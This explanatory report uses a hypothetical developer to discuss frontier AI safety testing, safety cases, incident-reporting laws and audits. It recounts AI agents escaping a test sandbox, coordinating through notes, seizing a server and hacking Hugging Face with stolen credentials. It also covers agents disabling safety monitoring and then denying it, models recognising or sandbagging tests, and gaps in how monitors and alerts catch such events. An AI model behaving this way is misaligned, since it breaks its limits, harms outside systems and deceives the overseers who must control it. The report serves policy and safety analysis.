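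Calder can also use the size of the weights to slow a theft. If Heron has one trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, a full copy is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If Calder limits outgoing traffic from the secure cluster to 10 million bits per second, sending out a copy takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't help if the thief can walk out with a drive, and it also slows legitimate transfers. At levels 4 and 5, Calder would also have to guard against spies on its staff and tampering with its hardware before delivery. That security takes years to build, so Calder has to start before Heron meets a trigger.

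### Tests for dangerous abilities

Once Calder has trained a usable version of Heron, it tests for the most dangerous things the model can do. Testers switch off Heron's refusals, give it good tools and let it try repeatedly. METR lists this effort to draw out a model's full capabilities as a common element of company policies. If Calder tests carelessly, it could underestimate what Heron can do, as OpenAI did with the model that attacked Hugging Face.

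If Heron succeeds at a break-in on 10% of attempts, it will usually fail a single trial, and a tester may wrongly conclude that it can't do it. But an attacker who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. Calder should report the success rate for one attempt and for as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make.

The tests also need a range of difficulty. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, with tasks in four grades. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's success rate as 63% on easy tasks, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top grade, "Elite". Easy tasks alone wouldn't have shown the limits of Astra's abilities, and Elite tasks alone wouldn't have shown any difference between the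 two models.

Calder then compares the results with the triggers in its framework. If a result is uncertain, Calder applies the stronger safeguards, as its rule for biological weapons requires. OpenAI began doing the same in August, when it couldn't yet rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

### Tests of safeguards and the rule of three

Calder then switches the safeguards back on, and its testers try to get past them. If they make 300 attempts to obtain help with a cyberattack and every one fails, that is only limited evidence that the safeguards work.

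If the true failure rate of the safeguards is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996, and statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, because safeguards that fail 1% of the time would still pass such a test about one time in 20. At a million uses a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day.

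| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, Calder therefore needs about 300,000 clean trials. Programs can generate and mark that many, but human experts can't. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so Calder would need roughly 474,000 trials. If Calder fixes the failure, it can't count the old trials, because they tested a different system.

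The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose Calder wrote 10 basic requests and had a program rephrase each one 30 times. If the safeguards stop one version of a request, they'll probably stop the others, so the later versions add little information. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 trials count as 300 ÷ 15.5, or about 19, independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 14%. Calder can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so the safest course is to write more requests from scratch.

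The trials also have to resemble real use, and the marking has to catch failures. If Calder's automated marker misses half of them, the bound doubles. Attackers make real use especially hard to imitate because they search for a request that works, rather than choosing requests at random, and then share it. Safeguards that stop 99,999 of 100,000 ordinary attempts may fail every time against the one remaining wording, and thousands of people could be using it within a day. So Calder should also report how many hours skilled attackers needed to find a way through, and pay outsiders to keep trying after release.

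### When the model recognizes the test

These calculations depend on Heron behaving the same way in tests as in use. This matters most when Calder tests whether Heron itself would misbehave, for example by evading its restrictions to finish a task. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, the laboratories' own research shows that models can increasingly detect when someone is monitoring or testing them.

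Suppose that Heron recognizes a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining n(1 − r) trials tell Calder anything about its behavior in real use, and the bound becomes

3 / [n(1 − r)].

If Heron recognizes 99% of the tests, 300,000 clean trials count as only 3,000. The bound on the failure rate is then 0.1%, or up to 1,000 failures a day at a million uses, instead of 10. If it recognizes every test, no trials count and there is no bound, however many Calder runs. Calder doesn't know r, the share of tests Heron recognizes, and a model that hides what it recognizes would make r look smaller than it is. The same problem affects tests for dangerous abilities, where a model could perform below its actual ability.

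When a model can recognize tests, evidence from situations that aren't tests, or that closely copy real work, may help where more tests of the same kind don't. Before OpenAI lets its staff use a new model for their own work, it replays records from Codex, its coding agent, to see how the model tends to behave. A replay of real work is presumably harder to recognize as a test than an invented scenario, though probably not impossible.

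### Use inside the company

Calder's own employees are the first to put Heron to real use. They can spot problems that no test designer thought of, but their work also gives the model access to much more that it could damage. At OpenAI, a model in this stage can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk. It requires alignment tests beforehand, applies the same filters against cyber and biological misuse as in its public products, and monitors all use of its frontier models. By default, employees using Codex must also have an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions and sends them back to the user.

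In July 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks and saw failures that its pre-release tests hadn't caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions before restoring limited access.

If 5,000 Calder employees each give Heron 20 tasks a day for 30 days, Heron will receive three million tasks. With no serious failures, the rule of three would give a bound of one in a million on the failure rate. If monitoring catches only half of all failures, the bound is two in a million, which is still far lower than Calder could show with 300,000 tests. But this bound is weak evidence about misuse, since almost none of the employees are trying to build a weapon. Calder would also bear the consequences of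 any failures during those tasks, so it would be wise to start with a few hundred people and no access to the systems that train its models.

The law covers this stage only in part, mainly through the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to California. OpenAI applies its compliance framework to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight, but the framework doesn't cover every risk from an unreleased model.

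### Outside testing: the Zero Energy example

An outside tester has less reason than Calder to want Heron to pass. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models from several companies, often before release. Its latest cyber test shows that an outside tester can find out a lot, and that testing methods quickly go out of date.

The AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's range "The Last Ones", which copies a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded fully in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with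 help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

On December 1 the institute published its results in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models worked without human help and found routes into the network that the designers hadn't planned. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

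| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen on its ranges before. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

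The reasoning behind the rule of three also gives a lower bound on the success rate when every run succeeds. For 12 successes in 12 independent runs, the 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%, so even this small test shows that the model usually succeeds on this network. Calder would need hundreds of thousands of trials to show that a failure is very rare, but a few can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability.

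It's harder to say what the result means for a real company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public wouldn't get the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Real defenders might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. The head start matters less for comparing the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had it too, since Sol failed every time. The result also comes from only one network, Zero Energy, however carefully it was built.

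Even with these limits, the costs should worry anyone who protects model weights. RAND's level 2 allows an attacker $10,000, enough for about 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. An attacker with a stolen or unprotected model of this quality could attempt far more than one person could on that budget, going by RAND's table.

The timing is another weakness. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model a few days later, which left little time to repeat a surprising result or fix its cause. Calder should give its testers several weeks, access with and without safeguards, and the right to publish without its approval. California doesn't require any of this. A large developer must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to involve any.

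### The safety case

By now Calder has test results, monitoring logs and outside findings, but no one has yet used them to argue that release is safe. A safety case makes that argument by stating a claim, breaking it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and giving evidence for each. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases.

Calder's main claim might be that releasing Heron with its planned safeguards won't let a person without expert skills carry out a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage. Heron is capable enough to help with such an attack, so Calder can't argue that it lacks the ability. It has to rely on these claims instead:

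- Attackers can reach Heron only through Calder's servers, because the weights are secure.
- The filters stop almost all dangerous requests.
- Investigators find the remaining attackers before they can finish.

Writing the argument out makes it easier to see what would break it. If someone steals the weights, the other two claims no longer matter. Those two claims may also fail together. Suppose Calder expects 200 serious attempts a year, its filters miss 5% of them, and its investigators miss 20% of the attackers who get through. If the failures are independent, 2 attackers a year escape both (200 × 0.05 × 0.2). But people skilled enough to get past the filters may also be good at hiding from investigators, and in the worst case all 10 who pass the filters escape. Calder has to use 10 in its safety case unless it can give evidence for 2.

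OpenAI's guidelines for training runs say that a safety case should cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new abilities bring new complexity. AI developers have no theory for predicting how a larger model will behave that compares with an aircraft engineer's method for calculating how a wing will bend, so for now a safety case for Heron would contain a good deal of judgment.

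The people who write the case also usually want the model released, and it's easy to find evidence for a conclusion that the whole company hopes to reach. Calder can limit this bias by giving a second team the same access to data and the job of refuting the case, and by attaching that team's strongest objections to the version the chief executive reads.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's November document says that the company may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. The document says only that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decision at each stage, so OpenAI could release a model without the group's review. Calder could prevent this by requiring the review for every model that has met a trigger.

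A company can give some users more of a model's abilities than others. OpenAI offers its strongest cyber abilities to vetted defenders through its Daybreak program, and has a similar arrangement for biologists. Calder could first give Heron's full abilities to a few hundred security teams, so that they can repair flaws before attackers get comparable tools, and release a version with stricter filters to everyone else. This requires reliable vetting, because a criminal who passes it gets the more dangerous version.

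Some failures will still occur after release, so Calder has to look for them. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for users preparing cyberattacks or biological weapons. They can connect activity across several accounts, which a filter that examines one request at a time can't. Calder should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw Heron. Once customers depend on the model, withdrawing it will be much more expensive than delaying its release would have been.

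### The transparency report

The state laws require companies to publish one document from this process, a transparency report that comes with each new model and, in California, with each substantially modified version. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that every frontier developer must give its website and a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that companies already publish with their models, can serve as the report.

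The Future of Privacy Forum says all frontier developers must include the risk summaries, while ZwillGen says only large ones must. ZwillGen's reading fits the law better, because the summaries cover assessments made under a safety framework and only large developers must have one. Calder is a large developer, so it must include the summaries under either reading.

The word "summaries" leaves a lot of discretion. Legislators streamlined what the report must contain and removed requirements to disclose details of testing, and a company can redact the report much as it can its framework. Calder could write "we tested Heron's safeguards extensively and found no failures" and probably comply. A reader would learn far more from something like this:

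> We made 3,000 independent attempts to get help with a cyberattack, with all safeguards on, and none succeeded. The failure rate for attempts of this kind could still be as high as 0.1%. In a separate exercise, skilled testers bypassed the safeguards after 140 hours, and we fixed the weakness they used. We haven't repeated the full test since. Heron may have recognized that some of our tests of its behavior were tests, and we don't know how many.

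This version takes Calder little extra work and discloses no method that would help an attacker. But it reveals Calder's weaknesses, while a competitor can keep its own private by publishing a vaguer report.

In the EU, Calder must also write a more detailed report on the model and keep it up to date. According to Blockport, OpenAI has committed to reconsidering these reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and to revising them if further training changes what a model can do or a new integration raises the risk. If Calder connects Heron to its customers' email and payment systems in March, the safety case it wrote for a chatbot in January will no longer cover the product.

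## Reporting incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns

However carefully Calder tests Heron, the model will probably do something one day that its safety case didn't predict. The three state laws require frontier developers to report the worst of these events, which they call critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
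2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's act use the same list in almost the same words. The EU uses the term "serious incident" for an incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

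| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 (enforceable from August 2, 2026) |
| What to report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
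| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it | "Without undue delay" |
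| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | No separate summaries |
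| Public access | Exempt from public records law; anonymized yearly totals from 2027 | Exempt; yearly totals from 2028 | Exempt; yearly totals from 2029 | Confidential |

The EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

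The summaries of internal risk are the only regular information California receives about models the public can't use. They must cover any assessment a large developer makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Companies send them through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where the public can also report incidents. The public will learn little about any one company from the yearly totals, and because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep the companies anonymous.

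Pinnock, the maker of hiring software, has a different duty under Article 73 of the AI Act, which says providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. Latham & Watkins expected the guidance on this duty to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so the duty will probably have little practical effect on Pinnock before December 2027.

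### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI was running it with some safeguards turned off. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The problem had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents were supposed to get software packages from an internal server instead of the internet. In May, agents whose tasks depended on files they couldn't reach began leaving notes for one another on that server. By May 26, some had used the server to get online. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

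On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed late on July 4. While restoring it, responders discovered the takeover, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

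By July 8 agents were back online through the rebuilt server. On July 10 one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

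Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. KQED reported that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the test. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on July 21.

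OpenAI therefore took one day to disclose its role once it knew, but nine days from the start of the break-in to find out.

### Whether the law required a report

In July 2026, only California's and the EU's reporting duties were in force. The three states define an incident alike, so companies would have to report the same incidents in each, but by different deadlines.

The first clause of the definition requires death or bodily injury, and no published account of the break-in mentions any. The third clause has the same requirement, so it doesn't apply either, even though OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents.

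The second clause comes closer to applying, because the agents escaped OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But nothing published about the break-in suggests harm above the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count toward that threshold.

The fourth clause requires no injury or damage, so it is the hardest to rule out. The agents deceived a server by forging administrator credentials to get past OpenAI's controls, but the act doesn't specify whether deceiving a developer's computers counts as deceiving the developer. There is an exception for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and evade controls. OpenAI could argue that it applies because the test was designed to provoke hacking, but ExploitGym was supposed to keep the agents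 inside the test environment. The clause also requires evidence of higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI, in a legal commentary, calls it "far from clear" whether the hack had to be reported. Snow's view is easy to defend under the first three clauses, but a cautious company would have reported the hack under the fourth.

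The break-in doesn't fit the EU's definition neatly either, because it caused no known injury or irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches looks like a better match. OpenAI has filed an EU report on a different event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson wouldn't say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. So outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the deadline.

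The same problem arises with four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models reckless but found no attempt at concealment, so the fourth clause, which requires deception, doesn't apply.

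A case that OpenAI described in October fits that clause better. ABC News reported that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, so it is debatable whether the case showed a higher catastrophic risk. If OpenAI reported the case to California, the report is confidential.

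### Late discovery

The US deadlines limit how long a company can wait to report an incident after learning of it, but not how long it can take to notice one. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

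In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic disclosed it in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Neither event seems to meet the states' definition of an incident. Even if one did, a company that took 57 days to notice it and three more to report it would satisfy the 72-hour rule. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. This stops a company from ignoring evidence it already has, but doesn't make it check its logs. Legislators could start the 72 hours when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident, or set a time limit, such as a week, for developers to review the records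 of any test that could reach the internet.

### From the first alert to the report

Suppose Calder's monitoring raises an alert about Heron at 9:00 on a Monday. By 14:00 on Tuesday, an engineer has logs showing that Heron switched off a monitor during ordinary work and then told a reviewer it hadn't. At 10:00 on Thursday, Calder's incident committee decides this was a critical safety incident.

In Illinois, the 72 hours start on Tuesday, when Calder has enough evidence for a reasonable belief, and end at 14:00 on Friday. New York's law also refers to when the company determines that an incident happened. Counting from that determination on Thursday would give Calder until 10:00 on Sunday, but assuming that a committee's schedule can postpone the deadline would be risky. California's 15 days run from discovery, and Tuesday is the safest start date there too. If Calder learns at any point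 that someone is in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell an authority that can act.

Calder therefore needs someone on call who can decide to report without waiting for the committee. That person also needs good information from triage, the first sorting of alerts by seriousness. OpenAI's staff traced the June 27 alert to a test and let the test continue. The more useful question was whether the agents had done anything the test didn't allow. OpenAI is now writing triggers based on severity, which will include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents.

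Calder should copy the logs to a system that the model can't change before anyone starts repairs. OpenAI preserved the agents' files from an outside account before removing them, and credentials in those files connected its investigation with Hugging Face's. That connection would have taken longer to find if responders had deleted the files without saving them.

The first report can be short. The state forms cover the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use. Calder can amend the report later, so it doesn't need to finish its investigation first. If it decides not to report, it should write down why, since the attorney general may ask a year later.

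None of the three state laws requires Calder to tell the company whose systems its model entered, but other laws sometimes do. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that all 50 states require notice to people when a breach exposes certain personal information. Publicly traded companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Even where no law requires it, Calder should tell the victim immediately, because the victim may still have an intruder in its systems.

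The last step is correction, and it's easy to stop too early. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses the agents had used and told the server software's maker about the flaw. The agents were back online within two days. Closing the first way out was not enough, because they still had reason to look for another. Calder could require anyone who wants to restart a test to explain in writing why the model won't do it again.

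### Employees who raise concerns

An employee may see a problem before the company is willing to call it an incident. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a danger, and from using contracts such as non-disclosure agreements to prevent the report. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as a salesperson who learns of a danger, have to rely on general whistleblower law.

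To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the frontier law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. In Illinois, they can also report to the state's emergency management agency. These protections don't cover reports to journalists.

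An OpenAI engineer would have had difficulty proving on June 27 that a suspicious scan of the internal network was a substantial danger to the public. Reporting a violation may be easier. If a large developer's safety framework commits it to stopping any test in which a model leaves its environment, and the company lets such a test continue, an employee can report that.

Large developers in both states must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company has to send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses. An employee who reports anonymously may still be identifiable if only three people had access to the log in question. Calder could let staff report through an outside law firm, which can remove identifying details before anyone at Calder reads the report.

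The states differ most in what an employee can do after retaliation. California lets the employee sue, seek a court order and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other penalty, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The Illinois act has no such provisions and leaves enforcement to the attorney general (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), though the state's general whistleblower law still applies. Connecticut has adopted protections similar to California's. Its ban on retaliation took effect in October 2026, and companies must have an anonymous reporting channel starting in January.

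Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the duties in all three frontier laws. But the RAISE Act has no section on them, so employees in New York depend on general state law. Calder would do best to apply California's rules to all its staff, since it would be hard to justify protecting only some members of a team when they raise concerns.

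### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The state laws mostly don't cover near misses, except for deception under the fourth clause. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked for stricter rules since the July hack. A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight.

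The events of July 5 are the best argument for such a rule. That evening, OpenAI's responders opened a security incident after finding that agents had taken over a server. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on the evening of July 8, more than two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A report wouldn't have stopped them by itself, but someone senior would have had to find out what the agents had been doing and sign an account of it. OpenAI's technical report says that the significance of the agents' communication wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible at the time. LawAI adds that governments know far less about AI risks than the companies do, and that evidence from real incidents could settle disagreements that theory can't.

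The objection about volume is serious. Calder's staff give Heron 100,000 tasks a day. If Heron tries to get around a restriction in one task out of 10,000, that makes 10 near misses a day, or 3,650 a year. If each report takes two hours to read, this one company would occupy about four full-time officials. An important report could easily go unread among thousands about minor events, such as Heron trying a blocked website and giving up.

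Reports could also expose weaknesses, since a state office that holds descriptions of every developer's unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for hackers. A company may also fear that what it reports will be used against it in court. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI cites problems the company had itself disclosed, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. That helps a little, but it doesn't prevent the reported facts from being used against a company.

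A narrower rule would avoid most of this. Developers would have to report within 72 hours only when a model gets past a boundary, for example by reaching the internet without permission, using credentials it wasn't given or disabling a monitor. They could count failed attempts in their existing quarterly summaries. In the first report, the company would describe what the model did but withhold the technical details until it had fixed the flaw. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report in May, when its staff first saw agents online.

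## Independent audits, regulators and penalties

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois is the first state to require an outsider to check both. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, because a large frontier developer can no longer rely only on documents it wrote itself. California and New York do not require this check.

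### How an Illinois audit would run

Calder is already a large frontier developer, so from January 1, 2028, it must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor must check Calder's compliance with the act and assess its internal controls, the procedures that make sure staff follow the rules. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The first reports may not appear until late 2028, since an auditor needs a period of compliance to examine.

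LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill, lists access among the subjects of the bill's audit rules. An audit's usefulness will depend largely on that access. An auditor who sees only Calder's framework and transparency reports can confirm that they exist and cover the right subjects. To find out whether Calder followed them, the auditor needs test logs, incident records, the approvals for each release and private conversations with the staff who did the work. The auditor could rerun a few tests on Calder's own servers rather than take a copy of Heron's weights, which would add little and create a second place they could be stolen from.

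The auditor's report must state whether Calder has substantially complied with the act. If it hasn't, the report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Calder must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Calder must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

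"Substantially" leaves room for judgment, and so does sampling. Suppose Calder's framework requires staff to clear any serious alert within 30 minutes or halt the job, and Calder had 2,000 such alerts last year. The auditor picks 60 at random and finds that staff handled them all correctly. By the rule of three, staff could have mishandled about 5% of all the alerts, or 100. If they mishandled only one, a sample of 60 has a 3% chance of including it. That one could be the alert that mattered, like OpenAI's alert of June 27. The auditor should therefore read every alert in the highest category and sample only the rest.

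According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR and similar evaluators have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If the monitor misses an event, there is no alert, so an auditor who samples only alerts won't see it. A good auditor would also search some raw logs for events the monitor should have caught.

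### Following the framework and being safe

A company can comply with its framework and still release a dangerous model. Suppose Calder's framework promises that testers will try 300 times to get past a model's safeguards before each release, and that Calder will release the model only if every attempt fails. Calder does this and gets a clean audit, but by the rule of three, the safeguards could still fail 1% of the time.

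If the framework had promised 300,000 attempts and Calder had stopped at 290,000, the auditor would have had to record a deviation, even though Calder would have tested this model nearly a thousand times more thoroughly. A compliance audit can therefore give companies another reason to promise little.

To judge whether the framework makes Heron safe, someone has to examine the promises themselves. They would need to ask, for example, whether an increase of 20 percentage points in workable weapon plans is the right trigger, and whether Heron recognized the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute does part of this work when it tests a model, and so does the internal team that tries to refute Calder's safety case, but neither is checking compliance with the law.

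The compliance audit is still useful to them because it can establish that Calder ran the study it describes, with the number of people it reports, and didn't discard two earlier studies with worse results. An expert's opinion on safety is of little use if the evidence behind it is false. Legislators could go further and ask the auditor whether the framework, if followed, would keep the risk below a stated level, but few careful auditors would sign such an opinion at present.

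### Finding an auditor

The Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist", according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), an opinion column in the Chicago Tribune. The description is fair. Accounting firms know how to collect evidence and resist a client, but few of their staff can tell whether a test drew out a model's full abilities. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Irregular are strong on testing but weaker on those auditing skills. A firm may also hesitate to train a team for a market of perhaps a dozen audits a year.

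Independence is difficult in such a small field. An evaluator that tested Heron before release would be auditing its own work if it later examined Calder's testing. People also move between the companies, the government and the groups that study them. According to the author notes in the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, one contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. There is nothing wrong with changing jobs, but an auditor who hopes to work at Calder next year has a reason to judge it leniently.

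Calder also chooses and pays its auditor, which creates the same pressure. Financial auditing has long had this problem. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate, and created a public board to inspect the auditors. Illinois could adopt all three measures for AI audits.

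Legislators could also take the choice of auditor away from the company. The state agency can already charge large frontier developers fees that divide the cost of administering the act among them. Legislators could add the cost of audits to those fees and let the agency assign the auditors. Calder would still pay, but it couldn't drop an auditor for reporting bad news. The agency would need staff who can recognize a competent auditor, and such people are also scarce.

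The hardest problem may be the lack of standards for auditing AI safety. Generally accepted auditing standards were written for financial statements. Their rules about evidence and independence carry over, but they provide no way to judge whether a filter against weapons requests is good enough. If a company promises "adequate safeguards" in its framework, two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about whether it has them. The state could publish a list of what auditors must inspect, starting with what is easiest to check, such as whether the company registered its tests in advance and reported all of them.

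Publishing a full audit of Heron would reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use, so some redaction is necessary. But Calder makes the redactions, and it also has a reason to hide embarrassing findings. To guard against this, the auditor could write the public summary and state what kinds of information Calder removed. State officials could read the sensitive parts on Calder's premises without taking a copy.

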